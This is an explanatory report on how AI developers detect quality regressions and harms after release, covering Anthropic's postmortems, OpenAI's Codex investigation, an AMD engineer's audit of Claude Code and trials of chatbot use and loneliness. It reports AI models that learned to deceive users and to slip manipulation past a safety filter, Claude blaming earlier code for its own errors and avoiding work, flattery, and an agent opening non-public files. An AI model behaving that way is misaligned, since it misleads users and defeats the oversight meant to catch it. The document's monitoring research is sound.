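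No experiment described here tested a guardrail in a live rollout. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who had a second model, GPT-4o mini, check the training conversations and remove the ones it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm but did not reliably eliminate it. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather, and the filter mostly let this through.

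A guardrail used only to decide whether to release a finished update should be more reliable than a filter used during training, because the model has had no chance to learn what gets past it. That advantage shrinks if the developer also trains with the same classifier, or produces dozens of candidates and releases the one with the best approval scores among those that pass.

General-purpose safety tests would make a poor guardrail. Williams and colleagues ran public tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models, and many scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding standard safety data to the training improved the scores further but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. The second model was better at detecting open encouragement of drug use or violence when given conversations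 like those used in training. Developers therefore have to run guardrails against this kind of harm on conversations with the users most likely to be affected.

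## User reports and production monitoring

A guardrail metric catches only the harms that the developer thought to measure. After full release, the first sign of any other regression is often a user complaint. The developer then has to work out whether the complaint stems from a fault in the update, a change in how people use the product, or one unlucky answer.

### How a complaint becomes evidence

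Engineers can act on a complaint when they can trace it to a particular answer and the exact system that produced it. A thumbs-down identifies the answer but not what was wrong with it, while a support ticket describes the problem but may omit the conversation. A public post may include a screenshot, and other users can say whether they have seen the same problem, but the post rarely shows which version or server was involved. An in-product report, such as one sent with /feedback in Claude Code, can give engineers both the conversation and technical records.

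In April 2026, a user on the programming forum Hacker News gave Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, the identifiers of five such reports. Cherny replied that he had read the transcripts. The records showed that every request had used the high reasoning setting, so Anthropic's recent cut to the default setting had not caused the errors. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, and suggested a setting that turns it off. Five transcripts from one user cannot show how common the problem was, but they gave the engineers a possible cause to investigate.

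OpenAI rebuilt its reporting tool in October 2025, after weeks of public complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a new /feedback form where users can label a report as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else. Engineers could trace each report to the hardware that had produced the answer, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

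Tracing complaints to servers matters because a fault on a few servers barely changes the total number of complaints. Suppose a service normally gets 1,000 complaints a week, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests. If users complain five times as often about those requests, the total rises to 1,032. Chance alone moves the total by about 32, so the rise wouldn't stand out. But complaints from the faulty servers rise from about 8 to about 40, which is almost impossible by chance. An engineer who can sort complaints by server would find the fault within a week.

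### Telling a decline from ordinary grumbling

Users often suspect that a model has got worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, many users in the second half of 2023 accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", but OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release.

The number of complaints also grows with the number of users. Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* reports that Claude's daily users rose from 4 million in January 2026 to 11.3 million in early March. If users had kept complaining at the same rate, complaints would have almost tripled with no change in quality. Developers therefore need to divide complaints by use. Even this rate can rise without a regression, because newcomers expect more or because posts about a decline lead people to notice errors they used to ignore.

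User complaints about Codex in autumn 2025 had no single explanation. They increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September, but OpenAI's staff had noticed nothing wrong and its main product metrics looked normal. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to think of possible causes and test them one at a time. It concluded that web search, two months of prompt changes, and two stray newline characters in the text it sent to the model were all harmless.

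The engineers did find several small problems. A bug had made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, which could cause trouble if interrupted. More sessions were also using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that answers got worse each time this happened. Some users may therefore have seen a real decline because their conversations had become longer, even if the model itself was no worse.

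### Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic has published two postmortems about declines in quality that users noticed before the company could explain them. The September 2025 postmortem covers three faults in the systems that run its models, and the April 2026 one covers three changes to Claude Code and two related products.

| Cause | Share affected | Start | Fix | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
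| Routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | A small group of users, size not published | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | Not published | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–10 and 17–18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Everyone who kept the default, which was most users | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
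| Caching bug | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt line on length | Claude Code users on three models | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The 30 days for the routing error are counted to the first release of the fix. Anthropic finished installing the fix on its own service on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September.

### August and September 2025: faults in the servers

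The routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers balanced traffic between servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. For an hour on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Coding assistants send so many requests that a small error rate can affect a large share of users.

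The corrupted output came from a speed optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. It inserted Thai or Chinese characters and produced obvious syntax errors in code.

The compiler fault had a longer history. To choose each token, the model's software calculates a probability for every candidate, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. On Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic uses alongside other hardware, parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. Sometimes the two parts gave different results for which token was most likely, and the software discarded the best candidate. Anthropic's engineers found the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

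In August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. This bug was in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, and it could make the method return completely wrong results for certain combinations of settings. It appeared or disappeared depending on what the chip had calculated just before, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

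Users began complaining about Anthropic's models in early August, but the company could not distinguish the first reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. On 9 September it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two issues. Three days later it added that one of them also affected Opus 3, an older model. User reports had led engineers to the problem on Opus 3 after they had withdrawn the faulty code from Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too, as a precaution.

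### March and April 2026: changes to Claude Code

Anthropic told users about the lower default effort in a message inside Claude Code. It had correctly predicted a small loss of quality from its tests, but wrongly assumed that users would accept it.

The caching bug was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To save computing, Anthropic stores a processed copy of the conversation, which it discards after a period of inactivity. When someone returned after more than an hour, the service would have to process the whole conversation again, so engineers decided to shorten it by deleting the old reasoning once. The code instead deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness,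 repetition and odd choices of tools.

After the deletions, the stored copy also no longer matched the conversation, so later requests took more computation. Anthropic believes this caused a separate set of complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. Someone sorting complaints by topic could easily have treated the two sets as unrelated problems.

According to Anthropic's dates, the lower default and the caching bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three changes was in effect from 10 to 16 April. The prompt line about length then hurt coding for four days. Each change also affected a different group of users, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

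### Why the usual checks missed the faults

Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. A stray character or a wrong word may do no damage if the model recovers and finishes the task.

Errors that affect a small share of requests are also hard to detect from a test score. Suppose a model solves 70% of 1,000 test questions, and sending a question to the wrong server halves the model's chance of solving it. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone moves it by about 1.4. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests affected, the score would have fallen by more than five points. Engineers could have detected that drop only by testing the live servers at that time, and Anthropic did not yet test them continuously.

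Anthropic's tests were too narrow to catch the problem with the prompt line on length. Even the right test needs to be large to detect a small drop. If an update lowers a score from 70% to 67%, a developer needs about 3,800 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Many Anthropic employees used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. The caching bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a tester who worked without long breaks would never have triggered it. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. After users complained, engineers took over a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

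Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Users who submit bad conversations therefore give Anthropic evidence it could not easily collect itself.

Engineers also struggled to link complaints to causes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them to that day's change in traffic balancing, because the change seemed routine. A staged rollout helps engineers make this connection only if the company treats such a change as a model update and compares servers with and without it.

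### What Anthropic told users and what it promised

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Dismissing complaints can weaken the evidence as well as the company's reputation, because users who expect to be dismissed have less reason to send careful reports.

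Many users also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. On 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company said it had changed the default effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. Less reasoning makes answers faster and also saves computing power, so outsiders cannot tell from the change's effects which was the motive. Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. It did not change the model's weights in March, but it knowingly chose slightly weaker answers for most users.

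After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous testing of the live servers, and tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

These remedies would probably not have caught the 2026 problems. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the models directly, worked normally throughout. The faults were in Claude Code, which decides what to send to the model, so tests that sent questions straight to the servers would have given normal scores.

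In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to remove the prompt's lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might trade intelligence for something else, which suggests that it had not always used them. A gradual rollout could have helped with the change to the default effort setting, because Anthropic could have compared the affected users with a group still on high effort. It would have been less useful for the prompt line unless Anthropic had also measured code quality in both groups.

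Users can check some of Anthropic's claims themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced it had removed the line.

### Stella Laurenzo's audit

The most detailed outside evidence about Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. On 2 April 2026, she posted an analysis of her team's own logs on GitHub. It covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, from 30 January to 1 April. She concluded that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

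VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, an unsigned blog post, describes the director's method in full. Her main measure was the number of files Claude read for each file it edited, since a careful programmer looks at related code before changing anything. The last column lists what Anthropic changed in each period.

| Period | Files read per edit | Changes at Anthropic |
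|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | Release of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking (9 February) |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | Lower default effort (4 March) |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | None of the changes in the postmortem |

Whole-file rewrites also rose from 4.9% to 11.1% of Claude's changes. Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik had written a script to catch phrases that suggested Claude was avoiding work, such as blaming a bug on earlier code or proposing a good place to stop. The script found no cases before 8 March and 173 in the next 17 days. The jump is less striking if Vanik wrote the script only after he had noticed the behaviour, and VibeCodeHQ gives no date for it. According to *La directrice de l'IA d'AMD critique vivement Claude Code d'Anthropic*, a French article on the audit, Claude sometimes blamed earlier code for errors that it had introduced itself.

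Laurenzo also estimated the length of Claude's reasoning from the length of a coded signature attached to each reasoning block, because Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning in most sessions by mid-March. In 7,146 cases where she could see both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, reasoning had shortened by about 67% by late February.

Cherny, posting as bcherny, disputed part of this on 6 April, saying that hiding the reasoning affected only the display and that an analysis of the stored transcripts might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Hidden reasoning does not explain the fall in files read per edit, because the logs recorded tool calls whether or not the reasoning was visible. He confirmed two changes that could have shortened the reasoning: adaptive thinking in February and the lower default in early March. He defended the lower default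 as the best balance for most users, but Anthropic reversed it the next day.

InfoQ concludes that Laurenzo's symptoms "align closely" with the three causes in the postmortem, though not every claim in her report has been verified. The dates suggest a weaker match. The prompt line on length appeared two weeks after her logs ended, and the caching bug could have affected only their last week. The third cause, the lower default effort, cannot explain the drop from 6.6 to 2.8, because most of that period came before the change on 4 March. Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, and Cherny acknowledged that it sometimes gave too little reasoning, but Anthropic did not list it as a cause in its postmortem. Laurenzo also said that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests.

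Her data don't establish the cause, either. They come from one team that did unusually demanding work, ran more than 50 sessions at once, and was increasing its use during the same months. If the team moved to Opus 4.6 when it came out, the early and late data also come from different models. As PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes, Claude itself wrote the report, and nobody outside the team has published a check of its counts.

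Laurenzo also found that reasoning was shortest at about 5 pm and 7 pm Pacific time, when American internet use is high, and took this as a sign that Anthropic reduced reasoning under heavy load. Anthropic had said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day, and it has not confirmed this part of the audit. Laurenzo asked the company to show how many reasoning tokens each request used, which would let customers check such claims. By then, according to Clubic, her team had moved to a competitor.

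### Testing a hosted model from outside

A customer without months of logs can test whether an API still serves the same model by comparing many answers from one date with many from another. Single answers are not enough, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and will often answer the same question differently.

A simple test is to ask the model 100 times for a one-word cat name, then repeat this a month later. Suppose it answered "Luna" 60 times in the first batch and 40 in the second. If the model had not changed, a gap that large would appear in about one test in 200.

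A permutation test extends this to longer answers:

1. Collect several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, then do the same at a later date with identical settings.
2. Calculate how different the two batches are, for example from the share of words that differ between pairs of answers to the same prompt.
3. For each prompt, mix the early and late answers together, split them at random into two new batches, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this a thousand times.
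4. If the real difference is larger than 990 of the 1,000 random ones, the model has probably changed. An unchanged model would give such a result only about 1% of the time.

The customer doesn't need to know which answers are correct, and a few hundred short requests can reveal a change that would take thousands of graded answers to detect as a loss of accuracy. A customer who ran the test daily would need a stricter threshold than the usual 5% level, which would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

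A positive result shows only that the answers have changed, and the change may be harmless or even an improvement. Anthropic warned that fixing the compiler bug might slightly alter which unlikely words the model can choose, so a sensitive test could have flagged the fix.

A customer's tests can also miss a real regression. In early August 2025, a customer who sent 200 test requests to Sonnet 4 could have expected only one or two to reach the wrong servers. The chance also depended on where the customer bought access. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. In spring 2026, a test of the API would have found nothing wrong, even if the customer's programmers were getting worse results from Claude Code.

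Companies that build on these models therefore also test them on their own tasks. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan gives no details of the method. She also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are too close to be much evidence of a decline, though Nolan presents them as a sign of worse code.

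Companies that run models without supervision have the most reason to test. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer working with Claude notices a drop in quality at once, but in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until three tasks later. Other users found that Claude Code sent work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only by switching on detailed logging.

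### Automated monitoring of live conversations

The developer can check every conversation for problems, including those that nobody reports. The classifiers that compare two versions during a test can keep running after full release to detect faults such as made-up facts, flattery or unfinished work. Software then separates the daily results by model version, application build and server type.

This monitoring gives a rate that does not depend on who complains, and it can also find faults that users miss or even enjoy. Cherny's correspondent knew that Claude had invented a version number, but another programmer might have accepted it and found the error weeks later. Once engineers had linked such inventions to turns without reasoning, they could have counted those turns across all sessions and seen whether the count rose after an update.

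During its Codex investigation, OpenAI trained a statistical model to predict hourly user retention from features of people's requests, such as software version, time of day, hardware and subscription plan. The model and separate tests on each type of machine pointed to slightly worse results on some older hardware, and OpenAI removed those machines. Users could not have reported this cause because they don't know which machine answers them.

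Automated systems can also reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy. In one common design, a model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups so small that they might identify someone. Staff see the remaining groups and their sizes but do not read the conversations. Software still processes private conversations, so this design depends on users trusting the company's safeguards.

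Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, including whether people achieved what they set out to do. It studied the effects of users' expertise, but its period includes all three of the 2026 changes. With an average of about 13,000 sessions a week, the sample is large enough to detect a fall of about 1.4 percentage points in the success rate from one week to the next, if 80% of sessions normally succeed and the model classifies success accurately. To find the cause, Anthropic would still have to compare sessions with and without each change, because the mix of users and tasks also varies from week to week.

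A regression can affect the classifier if the company uses the updated model for labelling. Classifiers also count only the faults someone has defined. Anthropic added its check for stray characters after users had seen Thai in answers to English questions. OpenAI's users likewise reported the switches between languages before its engineers traced them to a bug and worked out how many sessions it had affected.

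## Long-term studies and the harms that short tests miss

Monitoring and user reports continue as long as a version is in use, but a developer needs a comparison to learn whether the version caused a harm, and most A/B tests end after a week or two. Tests that short miss some harms even when the arms are large and the software records everything correctly. The table groups these harms by why short tests miss them.

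| What hides the harm | Real example | Signal that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the behaviour | Flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 | A grader that counts flattering replies in both arms |
| The effect takes weeks | Growing attachment to a warm chatbot in a four-week British trial | The same survey, repeated for months in both arms |
| The event is rare and severe | Mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT | Staff who read individual messages from users and their families |
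| The harm falls on a small group | Emotional dependence among the heaviest users of ChatGPT | Separate results for people who were heavy users before the test |
| The harm falls on someone other than the user | An OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian government portal | Logs of the agent's actions, and reports from outsiders |

More users would help a test catch rare harms and harms to a small group, and more time would help it catch slow ones. Neither helps when users enjoy the behaviour or when the victim is not in the test, so the developer has to look for those harms directly. One fault can also fit several rows. For example, flattery that most people enjoy may contribute to a crisis in a very few after months of conversation.

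The first signal of a rare harm may not come from a metric. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 as one of the first signs of trouble. The reporters later found nearly 50 crises, or about one per ten million weekly users, so a canary of 5 million people could easily have contained none. An email to a chief executive reaches someone who can act on it, but it doesn't show which version the writer was using.

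For harms to a small group, the developer can gain a lot by looking at that group separately. Researchers often measure such harms with questionnaires and express a change in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance between a person's score and the average. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, a test needs about

users per arm = 15.7 / (change in standard deviations)²

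Suppose an update makes the tenth of users who use the product most more dependent by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average over everyone rises by 0.03, and the developer needs about 17,400 completed questionnaires per arm to detect it. Among heavy users alone, 174 per arm are enough. The developer has to identify heavy users by their usage before the test, because the update may turn people into heavy users.

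### The study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional well-being because of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which it demonstrated in May 2024. The voice sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers joined a team at the MIT Media Lab to run a randomised trial and to analyse how people were already using ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports both parts, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the trial.

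For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They paid $100 to each of the 981 people who finished. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a distant, professional one. They also gave some people a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, and others a practical one, such as learning to budget, while the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people who finished.

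The team registered its questions in advance and chose four outcomes:

- loneliness
- time and contact with other people
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use, meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy use

Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness and social contact at the beginning and end of the trial. The trial took its baseline for dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so it could not detect changes in the first few days.

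On average, people were less lonely after four weeks but socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it. The time of year, or four weeks of answering questions about their feelings, could have caused the same changes.

The comparison between formats used the random assignment, but the first analysis weakened it by matching people on how long they had used ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues reported that people assigned to voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text who had used it for the same length of time. People chose how long to talk after they were assigned a format, and the format may have influenced that choice. If an engaging voice drew lonely people into long conversations and text did not, then among people who talked for hours, the voice group would contain more lonely people than the text group, making the comparison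 unfair. In their revised account, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned format or task.

With about 327 people per format, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. It could therefore have missed a smaller average effect or a large effect on a few people.

The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whatever their group. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, but a few used it far longer. The heaviest users socialised less by the end and became more emotionally dependent. Long use may have caused this correlation, but people may also turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, or a third event such as a divorce may have led to both. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common group was the one given the engaging voice and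 no set task. Format may therefore affect how long people talk, but that tenth contains only about 98 people.

In the second part of the study, which covered ordinary ChatGPT users, OpenAI's software labelled more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support, without any staff reading them. The study compared a random sample of people who used the advanced voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most power users rarely or never showed any given sign. Among the tenth who showed the signs most often, they appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group almost completely.

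OpenAI also followed power users over three months. For most, emotional use stayed level or declined, but for a small number it rose steadily. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

The survey added little. In November 2024, 4,076 people answered its pop-up questions, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 power users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. People chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only on the website, although OpenAI had first launched the voice mode on phones.

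### The dispute inside OpenAI

The safety researchers thought ChatGPT should suggest a break to people in very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to push the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

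The critics were right about the design. Only 39% of the recruits finished, no group went without a chatbot, and the main finding was a correlation. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so adding one needed less evidence than withdrawing a model would have.

OpenAI could also have used the reminder to test whether long use does harm, which the trial left open. It could have shown the reminder to a random half of the people in very long sessions. If those people had then talked less and felt better than the other half, that would have been evidence that long use was harmful. The objection that the study lacked rigour was therefore a better reason to run this test than to drop the suggestion.

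### Longer and larger studies

Researchers have since addressed some of the trial's weaknesses. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest new experiment, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal calculations of one open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and assigned people to them at random.

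In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. People's sadness at the end of their conversations grew in every group, and faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

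A developer who tested a warm version of a chatbot for a day would have overestimated how much people would like it a month later. A longer test of return rates might not have corrected this, since people who are sad to say goodbye have a reason to come back. This weakens the argument that people eventually abandon a chatbot that serves them badly.

Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment grew while liking declined in 23% of participants. They estimated that the warm versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or rates of roughly 21% with a cold version and 25% with a warm one. A developer would need only about 1,500 users per arm to detect such a difference, but would have to survey them repeatedly for a month.

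Every participant in that trial had a chatbot, whereas *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than those who stopped for one, and the difference persisted two weeks after they had resumed. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, so the finding does not depend on people treating it as a friend. Participants knew how long they had to stop, which may have influenced their answers, and chance alone would produce an initial difference in loneliness at least as large about 3% of the time.

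If ordinary use of an assistant makes people lonelier, no A/B test between two versions would show it, because users in both arms would be affected equally. To detect a harm that the versions share, a developer needs a comparison group that uses neither version.

In another trial, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*. Students felt better right after talking to the chatbot, so ratings at the end of each chat would have made it look better than the journal. The researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmful, and that isolated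 people might benefit more from them than students surrounded by potential friends.

The year-long studies are weaker evidence of cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who kept up intense use reported lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mostly to spending less time with other people in person, but the differences were small. The second survey measured both well-being and time with others, so it cannot show which changed first. The results may also not apply to the 63% who did not take the second survey.

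Adevărul describes another study that surveyed over 2,000 people every three months for a year. More chatbot use predicted slightly more loneliness later, and more loneliness predicted more chatbot use to about the same extent. This supports both explanations of the OpenAI–MIT correlation.

### Measuring a slow effect in a live product

Online companies faced the same problem with advertising long before chatbots. People who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, which engineers at Google called ads blindness. A short test cannot detect it because the users have not learned anything yet. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe a way to measure it:

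1. Give both groups the old version for a short period, to check that they behave alike.
2. Give one group the new version for about three months and keep the other on the old one, with every user staying in the same group.
3. Give both groups the same version again and compare their behaviour.

In the last step the product is identical for everyone, so any difference between the groups comes from what people learned in the preceding months. Running the A/B test for longer would not isolate this learning, because seasons and other updates change the direct effect of the new version by more than the learning does. Google's engineers found it practically impossible to calculate a correction for such changes.

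An example shows why the final comparison matters. Suppose one group sees ten ads a day and the other sees twelve, and people click on 5% of them at first.

| Stage | Clicks per person per day, ten ads | Clicks per person per day, twelve ads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.50 | 0.60 | +20% |
| After three months, when the second group clicks on only 4.4% of ads | 0.50 | 0.53 | +6% |
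| Both groups see ten ads again | 0.50 | 0.44 | −12% |

A one-day test would show a 20% gain. The final comparison shows that the second group has become 12% less willing to click on an ad. After finding strong effects of this kind on smartphones, Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years.

The drawback is that the answer arrives only at the end. Google therefore added a third group, which it drew afresh every day from people who normally saw the old version. Those people got the new version for that day only. By comparing them with the people who had used it for weeks, the engineers could watch the learning as it happened. For ten different changes, it followed roughly the same curve:

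learned effect after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

Here *L* is the eventual effect and *T* sets how quickly people learn. If *T* were 30 days, a one-week test would capture about 21% of the eventual effect, and a three-month test about 95%.

A chatbot developer could use the same design to measure dependence. It would keep a random group on the old version for three months, then move everyone to one version and compare how often people in each group return, how lonely they are and whether they still check the answers they get. Kirk and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between people who discussed emotional topics and those who discussed politics. To detect an effect that small, the developer would need about 4,400 completed questionnaires per group, which means asking 88,000 people per group if one in twenty responded.

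Chatbots with memory complicate this comparison, because the version in the final stage would read the history saved under the earlier version. The difference between the groups would then reflect changes in both the users and their saved history. Developers could separate the two effects by switching off memory for a random half of each group, with those users' agreement.

A control group can also stay in place through many updates. Facebook keeps a holdout group that receives none of the changes the company is testing, to measure their combined effect over a long period. Collis used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to study the effect of advertising over nine years.

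A holdout would help catch small regressions that add up over many updates, which a developer can miss by comparing each version only with the one before. Suppose ten updates in a row each raise the share of flattering replies by 0.3 percentage points, taking it from 3% to 6%. To detect the first increase, the developer would have to grade about 53,000 replies from each version. If it compared the tenth version with a group still on the original, about 750 from each would be enough.

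### Why frequent updates make this hard

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or about one every ten weeks. A three-month study would outlast most of those versions, so its results would often apply to a model the company had already replaced. The developer would also have to keep an old model running on its own servers and apply security fixes without changing the model's behaviour. Users in the control group would miss months of improvements, and some might move to a competitor.

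Google used its slow studies to learn how to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. Its paper on this work, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and colleagues, 2015), found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on determined whether they became more or less willing to click. Google could then judge a change by its effect on ad quality, without waiting three months. As early as 2011, it had changed how it ranked ads to account for these effects.

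Chatbot developers would need many long studies before they could do the same. Each study gives one data point, and a dozen three-month studies would take three years one after another, or nine months if the company ran four at a time. Even Google had so little data that its engineers warned against complicated models, and their predictions worked poorly for changes to page design. A model fitted to text chatbots might also work poorly for a new voice or a new kind of memory.

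### Keeping people on a version suspected of harm

Medical researchers generally accept random assignment only while they are unsure which treatment is better. A developer who starts a long study because it suspects harm is already less unsure, and it will get an answer only if some people stay exposed to the possible harm for months.

A long-term study can put its control group at risk when the old version is the one suspected of harm. OpenAI's 2025 update for sensitive conversations, for example, greatly improved the model's scores on difficult test cases. If OpenAI had kept 100,000 people on the previous version as a control group, about 150 of them each week would probably have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning and faced a greater risk of a bad answer. A developer could send those conversations to the better version in both groups. The study could not then measure the effect on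 the people most at risk, but protecting them is more important.

If a developer suspects that the new version is harmful, it can withdraw that version from everyone and still carry out the last step of Google's method. Both groups would then use a version believed to be safe, and any remaining difference between them would show whether the harm had lasted.

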